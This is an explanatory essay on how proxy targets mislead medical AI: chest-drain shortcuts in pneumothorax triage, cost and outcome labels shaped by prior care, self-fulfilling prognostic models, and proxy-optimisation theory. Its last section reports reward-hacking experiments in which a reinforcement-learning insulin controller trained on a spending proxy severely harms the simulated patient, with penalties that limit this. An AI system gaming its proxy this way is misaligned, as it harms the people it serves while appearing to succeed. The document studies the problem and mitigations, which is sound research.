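Moving a film up the queue delays the films it passes. Suppose a radiologist takes t minutes per film and reads all flagged films first. A patient with n films ahead of hers would wait nt minutes without triage. If the software does not flag her film but flags b of the films behind it, she waits (n + b)t minutes. Triage therefore never shortens the wait of a patient it fails to flag, and it lengthens her wait whenever it flags someone behind her.

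For example, a woman with an undiagnosed pneumothorax has 20 films ahead of hers, at two minutes each, so she would wait 40 minutes without triage. Behind her are ten films from patients with chest drains. A detector that responds to drains flags those ten but not hers, so they are read first. She then waits an hour and would have been safer without the detector. If most of the ten do have a pneumothorax, the detector will look accurate on a standard test. Those flags may have some value, since a drain can block or slip, but doctors already know about these patients.

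### The chest-drain finding

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reported this weakness in a neural network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. This public collection contains 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

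| Pneumothorax films | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall figure of 0.87 matched the original model's published performance and gave no sign of a problem. But an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless, so the 0.77 for untreated cases matters most for triage.

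The paper reports that 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, which may be too high. If both groups are compared with the same pneumothorax-free films, the overall AUROC is an average weighted by the share s of pneumothorax films that show a drain:

A = s × A(drain) + (1 − s) × A(no drain).

With s at 80%, this gives 0.91, not 0.87. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax films in the collection's test set (63%), which would give 0.88. Other annotators found drains in fewer than half of a different sample. The exact share is uncertain, but any of these figures is high enough for treated patients to raise the average noticeably.

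By the same formula, if drained patients had a 63% share and retraining raised their AUROC from 0.94 to 0.98 but lowered it for undrained patients from 0.77 to 0.74, the overall AUROC would still rise from 0.88 to 0.89.

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case that differ in appearance and danger, and a model can fail on one kind while its average performance stays high. The researchers tried three ways of finding these kinds of case.

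In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test data, so the method can only find subgroups that somebody has thought of. The researchers applied it to a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. The detector missed about one fracture in fifty overall but one in ten of the subtle fractures, which a tired doctor is also likely to miss.

The chest-drain problem was found through error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. Nobody has to list the subgroups beforehand, but the expert has to notice the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to stand out.

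The third method uses an algorithm to cluster films by the model's internal representation of them, then compares the clusters' error rates. Among the pneumothorax films, 84% of those in the low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, a difference that a person comparing the clusters could hardly miss. But the method did not produce a useful split on a set of bone and joint X-rays, even though the model did badly on degenerative disease (an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.91 overall).

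### Drains or larger air leaks

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the network relied on drains, because a model that ignored them might also do worse on patients without them. Doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces and watch small ones, which are harder to see. Nakamura and colleagues tested a commercial detector that found 97% of large pneumothoraces but only 45% of small ones. Patients are in danger under either explanation, but the repair would be different, because removing a shortcut does not make small pneumothoraces easier to see.

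Films that show a drain but no pneumothorax help separate the two explanations, because there is no air leak to detect. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, trained pneumothorax models on ChestX-ray14 and on CheXpert, another public collection. The models scored films with drains higher whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, in both men and women. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, though small air leaks may still account for part of the difference in scores.

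Olesen and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier finding that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Another team had ruled out breast shadows as the cause. Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery, a more elaborate version of the clustering method, which led them to suspect drains. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. A model that relies on drains would therefore tend to raise more false alarms for men.

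They tested this by measuring the AUROC for each sex twice. The difference was statistically significant with drains distributed as they were in the data (p < 0.001), but not when they equalised the share of men and women with drains (p > 0.1). They conclude that the shortcut causes a large part of the gap. Other illnesses also differed between the clusters and might explain some of it, and a non-significant difference isn't necessarily zero. Still, collecting more X-rays of one sex to fix the gap would have left the shortcut in place.

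### Newer models and attempted repairs

Larger models trained on both X-rays and written reports have not solved the problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them, and five were better at detecting pneumothorax in patients with chest drains than in those without. The sixth showed no such gap, but this is not reassuring because it was no better than guessing at detecting pneumothorax in another collection of X-rays.

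Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in one of the six, MedCLIP, after training simple classifiers on its internal representations. The classifiers scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But software had supplied the drain labels for the films without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers inspected five of these films, three that the software had labelled drain-free showed a drain. Such errors mix the two groups, which can make a gap look smaller than it is.

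In a more severe test, Kina and Petersen (2026, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*) trained a model on X-rays in which drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together. When every test patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, the AUROC was 0.995. When they reversed the pattern, it was 0.23, meaning that in 77% of pairs the model ranked a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain. That is the wrong order for a reading queue.

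The repair corrects the score for how common the disease was in each group during training. Suppose 75% of the drained training patients had a pneumothorax and 25% of the undrained ones did. To treat the disease as equally common in both groups, the correction divides the odds for drained patients by three and multiplies the odds for undrained patients by three. A drained patient's score of 0.75 drops to 0.50, while an undrained patient's score of 0.40 rises to 0.67, which moves the undrained patient ahead in the queue.

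Kina and Petersen fitted a correction of this kind to real data, and the AUROC became 0.73 on both tests. The model had evidently learned something about pneumothorax itself, but the effect of the drain had masked it. The correction requires knowing whether each new film shows a drain. It also lowers the score on the easy test from 0.995 to 0.73, so a buyer whose test films mostly pair drains with pneumothorax could well prefer the uncorrected model.

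A doctor who knows about the shortcut can also ask for its removal during training. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician warned an AI coding agent about drains before it built a pneumothorax detector. The agent first trained a separate drain detector, then used its output to balance the training data and to penalise the main model for encoding whether a drain was present. The share of false alarms from films with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% the researchers would expect if drains had no influence. For patients without drains, the AUROC rose in all five test collections; at a hospital in Nagoya, it rose from 0.701 to 0.898. The finished model finds 68% of pneumothoraces in undrained patients and 55% in drained ones, which suits triage better than the reverse.

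### Commercial tools

The best evidence that a product can avoid the problem comes from *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers tested Annalise CXR, a commercial model trained on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 X-ray studies, its AUROC for simple pneumothorax, the kind that does not push the heart and windpipe aside, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in the studies without drains. The researchers suggest that the detailed labels were the reason. This is plausible, since a model that has to report drains and pneumothorax separately has to learn to tell them apart. But the study did not compare Annalise CXR with a version trained on fewer labels.

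The vendor, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no interests. Independent confirmation would therefore be valuable, particularly because the test films came from the same population as the training films and only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces were in patients without drains. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same product that also had authors from the company, did report a weak subgroup: the model was worse at judging the position of thin catheters inserted through the arm.

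A high AUROC among undrained patients also does not show how the model ranks them against drained patients. If a model added 0.3 to the score of every film with a drain, its AUROC among undrained patients would stay the same. But with a single cut-off for all patients, the software would flag drained patients more readily and put them ahead in the queue. Buyers therefore also need the sensitivity for each group at the cut-off the product uses.

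Nakamura and colleagues evaluated Fujifilm's CXR-AID at a Tokyo hospital, using CT scans to determine which lungs had collapsed. The software found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). The similar rates are encouraging, but a moderate difference could go unnoticed in so few cases.

Two other evaluations from 2026 do not separate patients with a chest drain from those without one in their main results. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. The system found 19 of 21 pneumothoraces, and about half of its pneumothorax flags were false alarms. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two unnamed products on 1,707 films with 20 visible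 pneumothoraces. The first found 60% of them and the second 85%, but only 4% of the second product's flags were correct. That product therefore flagged roughly 400 films, and moving that many to the front of the queue may not get a patient with a pneumothorax seen much sooner.

Regulatory summaries can have the same gap. The FDA summary for qXR-PTX-PE, a triage tool cleared in 2023, reports an AUROC of 0.989 on 613 scans, 201 of them with a pneumothorax. It lists "presence of hardware" among the complicating features in the test set, but breaks down the pneumothorax results only by sex and age.

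## Risk scores trained on outcomes that medical care had shaped

Medical care can distort what a sepsis model learns by changing the outcome it is trained to predict, even if developers remove every antibiotic order from its inputs. Whether a patient dies depends on both how ill she is and how she is treated. A dangerous illness can look mild in the records if treatment succeeds, and a sick person who goes untreated can look inexpensive to care for. A model that predicts these records accurately may therefore steer care away from people who need it.

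*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model sees information from after the time of its prediction. Even if every input was recorded before the prediction, the outcome can still depend on treatment. The paper calls this a causal issue and argues that checks for leakage and tests at other hospitals do not resolve it.

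### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Doctors would admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and send the rest home with antibiotics. Home treatment would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, who can catch other infections in hospital.

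*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The project team nevertheless chose logistic regression.

The warning came from a less accurate method that produces rules people can read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. This pattern was real in the records because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, the asthma patients' risk of death would have been much higher than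 average.

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk matches the records exactly and will also do well on held-out data from the same hospitals. But if doctors rely on it to send asthmatic patients home, 25 in every 100 will die instead of 5.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, trace the mistake to an assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. A model that ignores treatment estimates the risk "under current care". For a patient with characteristics x, this is

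P(death | x) = P(treated | x) × P(death | x, treated) + P(untreated | x) × P(death | x, untreated).

When doctors treat nearly everyone with characteristics x, the second term almost vanishes and the model predicts how patients fare with treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know how the patient would fare without it.

QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when they consider prescribing statins, has the same problem. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers ignored statins that people began taking during the follow-up period. As van Geloven and colleagues point out, someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins.

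### Why the project held back the neural network

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern as the rule-based method. They could have repaired that fault by, for example, dropping asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the network.

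Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern. Its advantage was that a person could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that a model can be easy to read without giving up accuracy. They used 14,199 of the old patient records, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing, and fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

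log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here p is the risk of death. Each fⱼ depends on one input, such as age, and a doctor can inspect its curve on a graph. Each fᵢⱼ depends on a pair of inputs and can be drawn as a heat map. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more opaque method.

The new model again gave asthmatic patients a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too had received earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s project had missed both of these patterns. The original neural network had probably learned such patterns too, according to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, so the decision to hold it back looks right in hindsight.

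However, doctors can correct a readable model only if they notice that a curve looks wrong. Suppose chest pain would triple the risk of death without prompt care but raises it only slightly with prompt care. The curve would still slope the way doctors expect, so they would probably leave it alone. Doctors who do edit a curve must choose its new shape by judgement, because the records don't show how patients would have fared without treatment.

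Correcting the asthma weight can also worsen the model's test score. The corrected model predicts more deaths among asthmatic patients than the records contain, so it fits those records less well. A developer who chose between the two versions by their scores on past patients would tend to pick the dangerous one, which would be a proxy optimisation failure. No hospital used the neural network to make these decisions, so the amount of harm that choice would have done is unknown.

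### Cost as a proxy for illness

Asthmatic patients looked healthier than they were because they received so much care. If the recorded outcome is the cost of care, people who receive too little care can also look healthier than they are.

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. This algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year.

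The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with how ill they were. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients, meaning that they matched the average costs of the patients who received them. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

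But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

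To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

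### Changing the label

The simulated correction used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody can know in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label (the outcome each was trained to predict). They tested each algorithm on patients who were not in its training data and examined the 3% of those patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
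|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three algorithms, the one trained on total cost is the best at finding expensive patients and the worst at finding sick ones. A buyer who judged them by how well they predict cost would choose it. This was the usual test, which the Society of Actuaries, for example, had used to compare ten widely used algorithms.

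Cost was a defensible label because it is easy to measure, sicker people generally cost more, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even for saving money, avoidable cost would have been a better label than total cost.

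The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

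That is a large improvement from a simple change, but the test favoured the new label because it measured the kind of illness the label was designed to include. Recorded illness also depends partly on care. Someone who never sees a doctor has few diagnoses as well as low costs, so a label based on diagnosed conditions can overlook her too.

The sickest patients may not be the ones whom extra care helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that they are also the patients with the greatest need. The study established that the cost label directed help away from sicker Black patients, but it did not measure how much their health suffered as a result or how much it would improve under the new label.

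### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

In the pneumonia and cost cases, care had shaped the records before anyone built a model. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model also affects outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how this can hide harm by imagining a cancer centre that stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because their predicted survival is poor.

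Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Six-month survival in the slow group is 60% with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, radiotherapy raises it from 20% to 40%. The centre has always treated everyone, so its model learns to forecast 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The centre then treats only patients with the better forecast.

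| | Slow tumours: survived / died | Fast tumours: survived / died | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 300 / 200 | 200 / 300 | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 300 / 200 | 100 / 400 | 0.71 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had the good forecast and the share of non-survivors who had the bad one. Here the AUROC is ½ × (300/500 + 300/500) = 0.60 before the change and ½ × (300/400 + 400/600) = 0.71 after it. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better after the change, although 100 more patients have died within six months.

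The theorem behind this example covers a deliberately simple setting. The model sorts patients into two groups by a single characteristic, and both the treatment and the outcome are yes-or-no. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or nobody. After deployment, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same, and neither group is certain to live or die.

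If the hospital reserves treatment for patients with good forecasts, and treatment harms neither group, then the AUROC cannot fall after deployment. If everyone was treated before, the group with bad forecasts loses treatment, and is worse off if it would have helped. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so an excellent validation result does not rule out this harm.

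A model's AUROC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a clinic that has never prescribed statins starts giving them to 500 patients whom a model rates as high-risk, and their rate of heart attacks drops from 30% to 15%. Another 500 patients stay untreated, and their rate remains 10%. The clinic has prevented 75 heart attacks, but the two groups' rates are now closer, so the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Someone who monitored only the AUROC might withdraw a model that was working.

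In this simple setting, only one group's treatment changes, so a rise in the AUROC has a definite meaning once one knows the old policy and the new one:

| New policy | Everyone treated before | Nobody treated before |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |

If the AUROC falls instead, each conclusion is reversed. The researchers suggest using this check to look for past harm where a hospital has already deployed a model without proper evaluation, and they advise against relying on it for new models.

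They also suggest that a low AUROC after deployment, such as the one in the 2021 Michigan validation of Epic's sepsis model, may sometimes mean that the model has helped patients. This is possible in principle, but the later finding that the same model was no better than chance before treatment began is a more direct explanation.

### How common the problem might be

The evidence for harmful self-fulfilling forecasts is mathematical rather than clinical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect and found harmful cases without assuming extreme values. In some of these cases, the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. But they used no patient data, and they assumed that doctors had previously treated everyone or nobody, which real doctors seldom do. They leave treatment policies that already varied between patients, and models with more than two groups, to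 future work.

The conditions are at least realistic. Doctors treating small-cell lung cancer use prognostic scores partly to spare patients with poor forecasts from treatment they expect to be futile. The surgeon Ewen Harrison gives another example in *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025), a collection of comments for journalists from the Science Media Centre. A hospital builds a model that predicts recovery from knee replacement, to find patients who need intensive rehabilitation. Places are scarce, so the hospital gives them to the patients with the best forecasts. The others recover slowly, as predicted, because they received less help.

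In the same collection, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, says the National Health Service does not yet use AI models that predict outcomes very much. He considers the problem less serious for diagnostic tools, since doctors generally follow existing procedures to choose treatment after a diagnosis. That is a fair limit on the finding, although QRISK3, a conventional statistical model, already informs treatment decisions.

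### Calibration before and after deployment

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, so it might seem better at detecting harm. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive.

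But a model that helps patients also loses its calibration. The statin model predicts heart attacks in 30% of the high-risk group, but because the clinic acted on the prediction, only 15% have one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment has not changed or the change does not affect the outcome.

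If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its forecast for a group equals both the group's old outcome rate and its new one. The two rates must therefore be the same, so any change in treatment has had no effect on that rate. This follows if the model fitted the historical data perfectly and the mix of patients has not changed.

A model that passes both calibration tests has therefore not changed the average outcome in any group it distinguishes, although individuals may have gained or lost. If a new treatment helps half of a group and harms the other half equally, the group's outcome rate stays the same and so does the calibration.

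A loss of calibration shows that something has changed, and the direction of the error can suggest what. If fewer patients survive than the score predicted, that is a reason to look for harm, though an influx of sicker patients would produce the same gap.

The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data, which can make matters worse. In the radiotherapy example, a retrained model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would be well calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.71, so the update would appear to have fixed the problem. Those patients would still go without a treatment that doubles their chance of surviving six months, and the new records would contain no evidence that it works.

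### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to start with the decision a model is meant to inform and predict the outcome under each option. They call these "predictions under interventions". For pneumonia, the relevant quantity is a patient's risk of death if doctors treat her at home.

Adding treatment to a model's inputs does not enable it to predict a patient's risk without treatment. The PREDICT model, developed from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and includes blood-pressure medication as an input. For one woman who smokes and takes the medication, it estimates a risk of 11%. If the entry is changed to say that she does not take it, the estimate drops to 8%. This does not mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk. People who take it have often had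 high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk, and the model does not include past blood pressure.

Training only on untreated patients has the same flaw, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated. Training only on treated patients is no better. A review of 58 studies of prediction models for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, found that all used only patients who had received it, though the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should receive it.

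Adding inputs to a model can also make its results misleading. In a model of Covid-19 deaths based on the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, and so attributed some of smoking's harm to the disease. The model's developers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but van Geloven and colleagues report that it nearly led France to leave smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

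Causal methods can correct for such problems if the records contain the reasons doctors chose each treatment and include comparable patients who received each option. The pneumonia model was built from hospital patients, so their records alone could not show how people with asthma would fare at home.

Randomised trials avoid the first difficulty because they assign treatment at random. Ordinary prediction methods can then estimate the outcome under each option. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see in practice. They also don't establish whether a model is useful. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

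*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that influence what they predict, describes holding out a group of patients who do not receive the treatment that the model recommends. Their outcomes give developers retraining data that the model has not altered. In the radiotherapy example, the model recommends withholding treatment, so held-out patients with fast-growing tumours would still receive it. Their survival rate would be 40%, against 20% for everyone else with such tumours, which would expose the harm that retraining had hidden. When a model recommends a treatment that works, however, the held-out patients go without it.

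## What happens as optimisation continues: three experiments

Hospitals and software companies usually tune an AI component more than once. They retrain it, rewrite its instructions or use another program to search for a better version, often against the same score each time. Early rounds may help people even if the score is only a proxy. Whether later rounds also help depends on what the score leaves out and how much of that the optimiser can change.

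### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies this question with a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The model describes the world as a list of features, such as how fast and how careful a service is. True utility depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can increase one feature without reducing another.

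In this model, an optimiser that fully maximises the proxy reduces every feature the proxy omits to its minimum. If one of those features were above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts.

Neth gives an example with two features, x and y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and a state is affordable if

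2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state the constraints allow has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who starts with both features at 3 therefore falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, but someone who starts with both at 2 rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, despite losing all of y.

Neth proposes two conditions for harm. Under Minimal Balance, some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum in every state with the highest true utility, so maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance is stricter. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. In the example, Actual Balance holds for the person who starts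 at 3 but not for the one who starts at 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, called Compactness. Neth objects that the condition implies harm only if the features left out of the proxy can fall far enough, and that it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

Actual Balance seems plausible for many safety-critical workflows. A ward whose nurses had no time for anything except alerts would probably be worse than an ordinary ward, however good its alert score. But the theorem describes only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins. A real component may never reach that point because it controls only a few features. An X-ray model, for example, can reorder a queue but can't cut the number of radiologists.

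Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when true utility starts to fall. This requires somebody to notice the fall, which Neth concedes is difficult because the effects may be delayed or have other causes.

### Locating the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand where optimisation will turn harmful. They write the gap between proxy and goal as

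ξ = M − G,

where M is the proxy score and G is how well a model does what its developer really wants. What happens under strong optimisation depends on whether extreme values are more common in ξ or in G.

For example, a company might test thousands of candidate models and keep the one with the highest score. If the models differ widely in quality and the test's errors are small, the winner will be a good model, and testing more candidates will help. But if the test occasionally overrates a model enormously, the winner will probably be an overrated one. In the worst case, where the overrated models also tend to be bad, a longer search makes the expected result worse.

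Maier and colleagues reason that developers can't write down G exactly, so they can't know how ξ is distributed or which of these situations they are in. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

The argument has some weak points. The mathematical results it relies on cover particular families of distributions in the limit of extreme optimisation, and they include a case in which more optimisation keeps helping. The paper calls the harmful case a plausible default because a proxy for human preferences leaves out so many things. This reasoning is reasonable for a general assistant, but less so for a component with one narrow job. It is also impossible to be sure that a given limit on optimisation comes before the breaking point without knowing where that point is.

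People can also measure a goal without having a formula for it. A factory can count injuries, and researchers can keep a second measure that the optimiser never uses. The experiments below all do something similar.

### A glucose controller that saved money

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too small a dose leaves their blood sugar too high, and too large a dose can make it dangerously low. In a widely used simulation, an AI controller chooses doses for a virtual patient. It uses reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favouring those that earn more reward.

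In 2022, Pan and colleagues used this simulation and others to test how an agent's capability affects reward hacking. They varied model size, training length, how finely the agent could adjust its actions and how much noise there was in its observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, past a certain level of capability, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. An operator who had watched a weaker version behave well would have had little warning of this drop.

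In their glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so a controller that spent more to keep a patient healthy could count as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues made the patient's health the true reward instead, which makes the task a better model of a safety problem. Their proxy favours lower spending on insulin and hospital visits, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the same set-up.

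Under the base policy, which is an ordinary dosing policy, this proxy correlates with health, perhaps because healthier patients need fewer hospital visits. But training on the proxy alone was disastrous for the virtual patient.

| How the controller was trained | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 |
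| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations and doses | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

One penalty compares the doses that the new controller and the base policy would choose in the same situation. A controller can keep this penalty small by giving slightly less insulin each time, but the small reductions add up and the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The other penalty also compares how often each policy reaches each situation, so it grows as the blood sugar drifts. With this penalty, the controller achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought.

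Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. Let ΔR and ΔP be the changes in true and proxy reward compared with the base policy, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the new mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

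Suppose r is 0.8. If training raises the proxy by 0.5 and χ² is 0.36, the true reward must rise by at least 0.175. If further training brings the proxy's total gain to 1 but χ² grows to 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

This partly answers Maier and colleagues. A developer who has measured r can identify some safe changes in advance without knowing where the breaking point is. But measuring r requires data on the true reward under ordinary practice, and the guarantee does not cover a controller that enters situations the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the bound sometimes cannot rise above zero even though a better policy exists. Their table reports the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward could not select so precisely.

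*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a more basic requirement, which is that some penalty strength makes a real improvement score higher than both the safe starting policy and the hack. Suppose the safe policy has a proxy reward of 10. A real improvement earns 14 and lies at distance 2 from the safe policy, while a hack earns 30 at distance 4. The penalty per unit of distance must be below 2 for the improvement to beat the safe policy and above 8 for it to beat the hack, so no penalty works. If the hack were at distance 20, any penalty between about 0.9 and 2 would work.

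The researchers looked for a workable penalty in four gridworlds, simple simulated environments laid out as grids. With the χ² penalty, they found none in ten runs of one gridworld. In the others, the share of runs with a workable penalty ranged from none to all, depending partly on how they turned the agent's learned values into actions. The method therefore suits problems like the glucose task, where cheating takes the patient far from normal blood sugar, better than problems where a hack looks much like ordinary behaviour.

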